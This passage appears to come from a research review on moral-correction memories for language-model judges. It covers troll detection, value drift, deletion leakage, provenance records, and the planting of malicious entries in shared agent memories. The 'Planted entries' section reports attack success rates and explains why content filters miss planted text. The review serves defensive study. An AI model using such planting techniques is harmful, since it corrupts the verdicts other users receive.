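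| XuanYuan, 70 billion weights | 93.5% → 94.1% | 53.4% → 49.8% | 97.0% → 98.9% |

All 15 models improved on professional ethics, but GPT-4 had written those questions from rules in the store, so the store always contained the right rule. GPT-4 itself gained three questions out of 264. On school morality, where people had written the questions, nine models improved and six got worse. The rules helped more with law, probably because legal answers often depend on a specific provision that a model may not know, while a general rule about helping others gives it little new information. On questions that GPT-4 had written from the stored laws, its accuracy rose from 84.4% to 94.7%.

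Curated rules have identifiable sources, and people can look up a law or a company guideline and campaign to change it. But legislators, textbook writers and employers decide what the rules are, and GPT-4 partly decides the NormBank ones. A company's rule about gifts exists at least partly to protect the company. Users also cannot object when a rule produces a bad verdict, which is the problem correction memories are meant to solve. A system could combine the two approaches by keeping curated rules in a shared memory and each user's corrections in a personal one.

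### Telling helpful users from trolls

Madaan and colleagues assumed that no user would give malicious feedback, but acknowledged that this was unlikely to hold in real use. In their worst case, someone gains control of a home robot through harmful corrections. They expected GUD-IR and the component for combining entries to help, but GUD-IR only searches for corrections that fit the situation, and a malicious correction can fit too. Friedrich and colleagues raise the same problem by asking what happens if someone reverses an entry's meaning. The reversed entry is still about the same subject, so the retriever will keep selecting it.

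*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt to detect malicious users. The team worked at Meta, whose public chatbot BlenderBot 3 was collecting conversations with users. Crowdworkers rated 31% of the users' messages in them as poor, and 42% of the poor ones as rude or inappropriate.

In the main experiment, simulated users labeled messages as safe or unsafe, and a model learned from about 200 of these labels. Half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. To find suspicious labels, Ju and colleagues divided the data into parts. For each part, they trained a model on the other parts and compared its predictions with the users' labels. They could then remove the labels that differed from the predictions, remove every label from users whose labels differed too often, or do both. The table gives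 the final model's error rate.

| What the developers remove | Helpful users only | Half trolls | Half "gaslight trolls" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| All troll data, identified in advance | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Judging users and labels together worked best against ordinary trolls because people who mislabel one message tend to mislabel others. "Gaslight trolls" submit only unsafe messages in subtle wording and always label them safe. None of the methods helped against them, and most made the results worse. The model had no correctly labeled messages of this kind to learn from, so it had no basis for detecting the false labels.

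Another version gives each label a score that combines its own reliability with the user's record:

score = *w* · *f* + (1 − *w*) · *g*

Here *f* is how well the label agrees with the model's prediction, *g* is the average of *f* over the user's other labels, and *w* sets how much each counts. With *w* at 0.5, a fairly plausible label (*f* = 0.6) from a user with a poor record (*g* = 0.2) scores 0.4. In a test on 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3, a score of this type identified bad messages better than a score based on each message alone.

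These methods are poorly suited to moral corrections because they treat frequent disagreement as a sign of bad faith. Someone from a small religious community who corrects verdicts on food, dress and work on holy days would often disagree with most other users. Even in the experiment, where no one sincerely disagreed, only 54% of the examples the best method removed were mislabeled. The methods also need several labels from each user (about ten in the experiment), and many people may correct only one verdict.

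### Planted entries

More recent research concerns AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks and store what they learn in memory. An attacker can try to plant a false or harmful entry there, and needs to succeed only once because the entry stays and can influence the agent later. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports an average attack success rate of about 50% on two agents. Agents that stored and retrieved more were easier to attack. Existing defenses against malicious instructions gave only partial protection, since a planted entry may look like ordinary information.

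Dash and colleagues excluded from their study both memories with several users and attackers who are users themselves. A shared correction memory has both, and users are meant to write to it. *SMSR* (2026) cites a success rate of about 98% for planting entries in shared memories. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) attributes earlier figures above 95% largely to idealized settings. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often attacks on moral verdicts would succeed, but together with the 50% they make it hard to believe that a memory open to everyone would be safe without defenses.

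Checking the content of new entries has not worked well as a defense. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* reports that earlier tests found both moderation filters and cleaning entries before storage ineffective, because the planted text seemed reasonable and harmless in context. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that checks made when an entry is saved are much weaker against anything more complex than a directly false entry. Moral corrections should be even harder to screen, since a malicious one can look just like an unusual but sincere opinion.

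Limiting what an entry can do based on its origin has worked better. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) compares five kinds of defense on eight models. In its new method, the limits set by an entry's origin still apply after the system summarizes or repeats the entry. No attack succeeded against this defense, and the agents could still do every legitimate task they could do without it. Scoring the trustworthiness of the content let through 68% of the attacks that disguised an entry's origin, and tracing an entry's history let through 47%.

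This approach could stop a web page or an outsider from writing to a correction memory. It helps less against a registered user with bad intentions, because that user's corrections have the same origin as everyone else's. The system would also need a rule for how much an ordinary user should be able to influence the verdicts given to other people. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes defenses against planted entries as an emerging area with little dedicated work.

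### Limits on what entries can do

The simplest limit is to let users write only to their own memory. The tests with synthetic users suggest that this works if the system reliably enforces ownership. A malicious user can then spoil only their own verdicts, though those verdicts may still affect other people, as with the managers.

For a shared memory, a system could require several independent users to approve an entry. The right number depends on how divided people are. With a majority vote of three, as in the previous section, a correction that 95% of people accept passes 99% of the time. One that 55% accept passes 57% of the time, and the opposite correction, if it came first, would pass 43% of the time. On a divided question, chance would largely decide which view everyone gets. Requiring approval from nine out of ten reviewers is much better, because the correction that 95% accept still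 passes 91% of the time, while the one that 55% accept passes only about 2% of the time. Corrections that fail could remain in the personal memory of whoever wrote them.

These figures apply only if the system picks the reviewers at random. If it accepts volunteers, an attacker with nine accounts can approve anything. In the comparison of five defenses, tracing an entry's history resisted attacks that used false corroboration, but failed when the memory had summarized or repeated the entry. Ju and colleagues suggest letting helpful users police the others, as Wikipedia's editors do with vandalism, but they did not test this. No experiment seems to have tested a review requirement for moral corrections.

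A waiting period before an entry affects other users is also only a proposal. It would give reviewers time to object and would slow down an attacker who wants quick results. But waiting would delay good corrections too, and it would not expose planted entries that have no effect until a particular context arises, like some of those in *MemPoison*. There is little evidence so far that review by users works. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), another study of planted entries, lists it among the defenses that the researchers did not systematically evaluate.

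The last safeguard is a set of basic values that no entry may override. Friedrich and colleagues proposed it but did not build or test it. Blocking every change to the model's original verdicts on protected subjects would also block needed corrections, such as one to Delphi's verdict that genocide is okay "if it creates jobs". The system instead needs a written statement of each value and a model that can tell when an entry conflicts with it, but planted entries have often got past checks of that kind.

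Someone also has to choose the protected values. A ban on genocide would raise few objections, but protecting either side's view on abortion would turn a disputed opinion into a permanent rule. Whoever chooses could use data on disagreement to keep the list short, for example by including only values that nearly everyone in several countries accepts. Even then, people may disagree about what counts as universal. In *ScopeBench*, annotators were unanimous on at least 98.6% of the norms in each culture-specific group but on only 93.0% of the universal ones. *ScopeBench* attributes the difference to broadly held values that people express in culturally specific ways. A value stated in general terms, such as respect for parents, could therefore win wide agreement and still lead to different verdicts on whether an adult child may refuse to live with their parents.

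## Whether people can read, trace and undo stored corrections

Reviews and limits on scope will not keep every bad correction out of a memory. Whoever has to deal with the ones that get in needs to know whether a person can read the entries, see which one the system used for a verdict, predict how an entry will affect other verdicts, and remove its effect.

### Reading the entries

A correction memory is much easier to read than changes to a model's weights because its entries are plain text. Anyone can understand the entry "Noise in the middle of the day is fine", whereas a ROME edit with the same purpose might alter a million numbers that a reader can't interpret.

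At ten seconds per entry, reading all 29,825 entries in the Revision Transformer's memory would take about 83 hours. A reviewer could search them instead, but a search by wording has the same weakness as the retriever. Someone looking for entries about lying to a boss could easily miss one about a false time sheet. In practice, most people will see only a few entries, so it matters which ones the system shows them and when.

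Users of commercial chatbots often don't know that a memory entry exists. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT histories of people who donated their data. Only 4% followed a message with an explicit request, such as "remember" or "note that". *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports a nearly identical share for 7,051 memory updates. A correction memory should have less of this problem because people know when they have objected to a verdict, though they may not know how the system worded the entry.

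*Memory Sandbox* (Huang, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2023) presents an interface that lets users see a chatbot's memory. Each remembered message appears as a separate object, which users can edit, move, delete or drag into another conversation. They can also hide an object from the model without deleting it. GPT-3.5 can combine several objects into a summary, and users can click the summary to bring back the original conversation.

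Hiding may be the most useful of these functions for a correction memory. A user could hide the drum entry, ask about the trumpet again and see whether the verdict changed. Huang and colleagues show what an interface can offer, but they left user studies for later and so did not test whether people would use it.

Later studies suggest many people would not look for such controls. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 15 people a chatbot with ordinary memory settings and asked them to imagine they had told it something they didn't want it to keep. Only three found the memory page by themselves. Seven asked the chatbot to forget the information, and two deleted the conversation.

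*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 people in China, most of them students or recent graduates. Some believed a chatbot's memory lasted only until the conversation ended, while others thought their messages became part of the model's training data. One had switched the memory on but never opened the page for managing it. Several wanted to approve changes to what the chatbot remembered about them, and one complained that ChatGPT announced each memory update but didn't show which memory it had used for an answer.

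Both studies are small and concern personal information in general, so they can't show how many users would check a moral correction. They do suggest that a separate settings page is a poor place for one. Showing the correction beside the verdict, with an edit button, would reach people when they have a reason to care. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) argues that regulation should require memories that users can inspect and edit, and should stop developers from hiding the controls deep in a menu.

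### Testing whether an entry caused a verdict

MemPrompt and the Revision Transformer make it easy to show which entry the system used, because ordinary code adds the entry to the model's input. The system can display the entry, the past situation and the similarity score. With GUD-IR, it can also display the generated guess, so users can check the match.

ChatGPT lets users trace some of what shaped an answer. A "Sources" list may appear below the answer, showing past chats, saved memories or files that contributed to it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the list may not include every factor. VentureBeat's *GPT-5.5 Instant shows you what it remembered* points out that an incomplete list could conflict with the logs that companies already keep.

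Even a complete list shows only which entries the model received. The model may have ignored an entry, or it may have reached the same verdict without it. The model's own explanation doesn't reliably show whether the entry had an effect either. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) describes a programming agent that has an entry about waiting between repeated requests and adds the delay to its code without mentioning the entry. MemPrompt has the opposite problem, because its prompt leads GPT-3 to repeat a correction whether or not the correction affects the verdict.

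A better test is to run the same case again without the entry and compare the verdicts. The effect of the entry on an "okay" verdict is

effect = *P*(okay | entry) − *P*(okay | no entry)

where *P* is the share of runs that end in "okay". Several runs are necessary because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. It also helps to run the case with the entry reversed, so that "noise in the middle of the day is fine" becomes "noise in the middle of the day is rude".

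Suppose someone asks about practising the trumpet at 1 pm, and the system retrieves the drum entry. The table gives invented counts of "okay" verdicts in 20 runs for three models.

| What the model receives | A model that needs the entry | A model that ignores the entry | A model that already agrees with the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entry as stored | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| No entry | 4 | 17 | 17 |
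| The entry reversed | 1 | 17 | 2 |

A user who saw only the entry and the verdict could not tell these models apart. For the model that needs the entry, the effect is 18/20 − 4/20, or 70 percentage points. For the other two models, it is 5 points, which could easily be chance. The reversed entry distinguishes those two by showing that the model that already agrees would have followed the entry even if it had been wrong, which is important to know before trusting that model with other people's corrections.

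Both versions of the test are worth running for precedents too. The facts of a precedent and its recorded decision can push a model in opposite directions, so removing the whole precedent may change little even when the model relies heavily on the decision.

A developer can delete an entry from the model's input or from the memory, and the two can give different results. In the telemarketer example, the friend's entry had a similarity of 0.90 and the writer's had 0.89. To test whether the text of the friend's entry affected the model, a developer can delete it from the input, and the model then gives its own verdict. To test what would have happened if the friend had never stored the entry, the developer can delete it from the memory and search again. The search then returns the writer's entry, and the verdict becomes "It's okay".

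Duplicate entries complicate the test further. If the memory contains two entries about midday noise and the model receives both, removing either one may not change the verdict, even though the two together determine it. Testing every combination of five entries takes 2⁵ = 32 versions of the input, or 640 runs at 20 runs each. That is practical for a disputed verdict, but not for every verdict.

The test also depends on records of where information came from and how the system used it. Without them, an auditor can only guess which entry caused a behavior, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems with lasting memories.

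### Predicting what an entry will do elsewhere

The removal test explains a verdict after it has been given, but someone deciding whether to approve an entry needs to know which future verdicts it will change. A developer can easily check part of this by comparing the new entry with questions that users have already asked, listing those above the similarity threshold, and running a sample of them with and without the entry. This might show that the correction about anniversary dinners also matches the question from the speaker who cheated. The check can't find matches with questions that nobody has asked yet.

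It is harder to predict what the model will do with a matching entry. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how stored facts about a user change a model's reasoning on questions where those facts are irrelevant. Their benchmark has 422 questions with no single right answer, drawn from collections of ethical dilemmas, career and financial advice, and other everyday problems. Human annotators helped remove questions whose answers should depend on who is asking.

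The experiment went as follows:

1. A model answered each question in numbered steps, with nothing in memory.
2. It answered again with a short statement about the user placed before the question, such as "I am a teacher" or "I have a distinctive nose".
3. Another language model, Qwen3-235B, labeled every step with one of 11 kinds of value, such as "cultural respect and tradition" or "security and stability".
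4. A program lined up the two sequences of labels as closely as possible and counted the mismatches.

The simpler of the paper's two measures is

drift = mismatches in the best alignment / number of steps in the longer answer

In one example, a user asks how to gently suggest that a man with thinning hair shave his head. Without a memory, all three steps concern cultural respect. With a memory that the user has a distinctive nose, the third step changes to "social equity and justice", so the drift is 1/3.

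Some drift occurs even when nothing relevant changes, because models' answers vary. Fang and colleagues found that meaningless additions, such as extra spaces or "Okay", did not significantly increase drift. Statements about major life events, such as a bereavement, increased drift by 78% in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 23% in Qwen3-4B.

All ten types of irrelevant fact about the user also increased drift in all four models. The paper reports the increases as effect sizes, meaning the difference in average drift divided by its usual spread. On the paper's second measure, which also compares how often each label occurs, the effect sizes were 0.77–0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.75–0.98 for Qwen3-4B, 0.35–0.49 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.37–0.49 for DeepSeek-R1. Facts about the user being transgender or having a disability tended to have the largest effects.

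The paper gives no separate figure for judgments of right and wrong, but it includes one example. A user asks whether it was wrong to ask a new neighbor if her African children were adopted. Without a memory, the model answers yes, because the question was intrusive. When the memory includes an entry that the user is conventionally attractive, the answer begins "No, you were not necessarily wrong". Someone reading that entry would have had no reason to expect it to affect this verdict.

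The example shows one answer of each kind, so the change could be random. The labels are also questionable, since all three steps changed from "cultural respect and tradition" to "emotional depth and authentic connection" even though the later answer still discusses whether the question was intrusive. One of the researchers checked 100 labels and agreed with 95, so such doubtful cases may be uncommon. Fang and colleagues measured changes in the stated reasons, and the final answers often remained plausible, so a high drift score doesn't mean that the verdict changed.

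The memories in this experiment were facts about users, and nobody seems to have run it with moral corrections. A correction might cause less drift because it concerns a specific subject, or more because it is meant to change the model's judgment. Further training reduced drift in three small models (from 0.309 to 0.186 in the best case), but no single method worked best for all three. This kind of training also changes the model's weights, which a correction memory is supposed to leave unchanged.

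*Remembered as Brief* (2026) shows that such effects are easy to misread. Models wrote notes after a chat in which a user had made a passing remark, and 78–100% of the notes mentioned anxiety, numbers or forms. With these notes, Gemini left important information out of later answers 14 percentage points more often than with no memory. But most of that increase also appeared after the same chat without the remark, so a developer who blamed the stored trait would have been mostly wrong. The remaining 3 points were not statistically significant. For DeepSeek, the difference between the chats with and without the remark was 8 points, which was significant.

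People reviewing entries can therefore do little more than read the text and try a test run. Automatic screening cannot yet replace their review, because the classifiers trained on MIST could not reliably identify harmful memories either.

### What deletion undoes and what it leaves

Deleting an entry requires no retraining. The retriever can no longer find it, so the next similar question gets the model's own verdict or one influenced by the next closest entry. Deletion is simple in MemPrompt and the Revision Transformer because they store each correction separately and don't write summaries.

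Many newer memory systems do write summaries, which makes deletion much harder. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) describe a user, Alice, who tells an assistant her new door code. The assistant writes a summary of the day and a separate note of the code, and later uses the summary to write a profile of her. If Alice deletes her message, the code may remain in the summary, the note and the profile. They also found that Mem0, the memory system that did worst in the sycophancy tests, copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

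A moral correction can spread in the same way. Suppose a user stores "reading a partner's messages is fine if you suspect something", and the system summarizes this as "user thinks suspicion justifies checking up on people". Deleting the original would leave the summary in place, and the summary states a broader and worse principle.

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) used invented secrets to test whether deleted information can still be recovered from an agent. One copy of an agent received a secret, stored it, summarized its memory and then deleted the original record. Another copy went through the same steps without receiving the secret. A single question recovered the secret from the first copy about two thirds of the time, and never from the second. This is unsurprising, because the summaries repeated the original text word for word. But in another experiment,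 only separate parts of the secret remained, and three models still reassembled it in 62–99% of cases.

When Saleh and colleagues also deleted or rebuilt every summary that had used the original record, no secrets came back. That worked because the benchmark kept a complete list of each summary's sources, which real systems may not have. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) warns that the sources a model cites for a memory may cover only part of the history behind it.

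Ameur and colleagues treat everything the model could see while writing a memory as a source of that memory, so they don't have to rely on the model's citations. Their system, Linera, encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of all its sources. Destroying the original message's key makes everything derived from that message unreadable, including copies in backups, without anyone having to find them. In their largest test, an attacker with all the files and current keys recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion and none with Linera.

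The drawback is that deletion also destroys memories that merely had the deleted message among their sources. If users delete a random share *p* of messages, a memory with *f* sources survives with probability

(1 − *p*)^*f*

If *p* is 1%, a memory written from four messages survives 96% of the time, and one written from 100 messages only 37%. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages destroyed 73% of the memories when the model summarized whole sessions, but 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) also notes that removing one message may require removing an entire summary. Summaries reduced sycophancy in the MIST experiments because they kept both sides of a conversation, but they also make a single bad correction harder to remove.

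Other entries can preserve a deleted entry's effect even if none of them came from it. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) planted 456 secrets in long conversations, along with ordinary messages that together revealed them. After the system had deleted the message that stated a secret and everything derived from it, a model given the remaining evidence could still work out 85–99% of the secrets. Deleting ten more messages, chosen by a language model, left 39–76% recoverable. The researchers wrote the evidence to be sufficient, so these rates don't apply to ordinary conversations. The result does show that a chatbot's failure to mention something is weak evidence that its memory no longer contains it.

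In a correction memory, the equivalent is a user who has stored ten entries that put work before religious duties. Deleting one may not change the verdicts, because the other nine support the same view. Someone may also see an "okay" verdict that came from a bad entry, accept it, and store a similar correction of their own. The system shouldn't delete that second entry automatically, since its author may have good independent reasons for it, but it could ask the author to review it.

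Deletion also has no effect on models that developers have already trained on the store. Madaan and colleagues expected collected corrections to go into the next version of the model, and GUD-IR's guessing model also learns from corrections. Removing an entry's influence from those weights would require retraining without it, or "unlearning" methods that try to get the same result with less computation. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes text that remains readable after deletion, influence that remains on a system's decisions, and information that someone can reconstruct from what is left. To check that a correction's influence is gone, and not just its text, a developer would have to compare the system's verdicts after deletion with those of a copy that never had the entry, much as Saleh and colleagues did with secrets.

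Commercial deletion controls do less than their names suggest. According to OpenAI, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory ChatGPT saved from it, and deleting the memory does not delete the chat. Choosing "Don't mention this again" deletes neither. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. One person Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed doubted that deleting a memory removed it from the company's database, which is a reasonable doubt for at least the first month. OpenAI may also use chats and memories from personal accounts for training unless the user has switched this off.

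### The cost of keeping moral confidences

Storing entries as plain text makes them easy to inspect, but it also exposes what people have confided. People ask a moral judgment model about cheating, drug use, family quarrels and lies to employers, and a useful correction often adds more detail. For example, the entry that explains what "using again" means records that John takes drugs.

General-purpose chatbots already store personal and psychological information. In the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues examined, 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o assigned the labels, and it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time in a check of the legal categories.

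Xu and colleagues asked 146 people what they had told an AI system and later wanted it to forget. Their answers covered 179 incidents in 15 categories, including romantic relationships, family matters, ideological beliefs, and stigmatized activities that may attract moral judgment. People would ask a moral judgment model about much the same topics.

The researchers then built FENCE, which keeps conversations out of memory if they fall into categories the user has chosen, and shows the reason. Of the 15 people who tried it, 12 found its memory easier to understand than the ordinary version's. But a correction memory that excluded all these categories would lose many of its most useful entries. FENCE also excludes whole conversations, and one participant objected that this could discard months of unrelated material.

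When users share a memory, displaying an entry beside a verdict could show one user's story to another. The people in the story, such as John or a partner who cheated, never agreed to have it stored. A system could keep the original exchange in the first user's personal memory and share only a general version, without names or unusual details. Reviewers would then have less information for judging whether the correction was right, and the general version might omit the detail the verdict depends on.

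### What a useful record contains

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists what a system must record about a memory for people to hold it accountable: where the memory came from, the circumstances in which the system retrieved it, when it is valid, any conflicts with other memories, and what it later influenced. The table applies this list to the drum correction.

| Part of the record | Example | Use |
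|---|---|---|
| Author | An account number | Finding the author's other entries if one proves malicious |
| Date and period of validity | Stored March 3, still in force | Finding outdated norms and the verdicts an entry could have affected |
| Original exchange | The drum question, the verdict "rude" and the user's full objection | Checking that the entry matches what the user meant |
| Scope | Midday noise when nobody nearby is asleep; author only | Keeping the entry away from cases and people it doesn't suit |
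| Changes and conflicts | Conflicts with an entry about a neighbor on night shifts | Reviewing related entries together |
| History of use | Trumpet at 1 pm, similarity 0.91, model version, full input, verdict "okay" | Repeating the removal test and finding people who received bad advice |

*LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for AI agents with some of these features. It stores each fact with its source and the period in which it was true, and uses explicit rules instead of a language model to decide which value is current. One version also searches the original conversation, and when a user deletes a fact, it erases the relevant parts of that conversation. On new simulated programming sessions, this version answered 91.1% of questions correctly, compared with 83.3% for a model that received the whole history. Keeping such records therefore need not make a memory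 less useful, at least for facts about software. But a rule that treats the latest value as current suits a changed file name much better than a moral disagreement, where the latest entry may come from the most persistent user.

The history of use is the most valuable part of the record and also the most intrusive. It lets a developer find everyone who received a verdict based on a bad entry, which deletion alone can't do. But it also links the entry to other people's questions, which may be private too. After a deletion, the system could keep only the entry's number, the dates and a list of the verdicts that used the entry, without any of the text. It could still warn the users who received those verdicts, but nobody could repeat the removal test to find out which ones the entry had changed.
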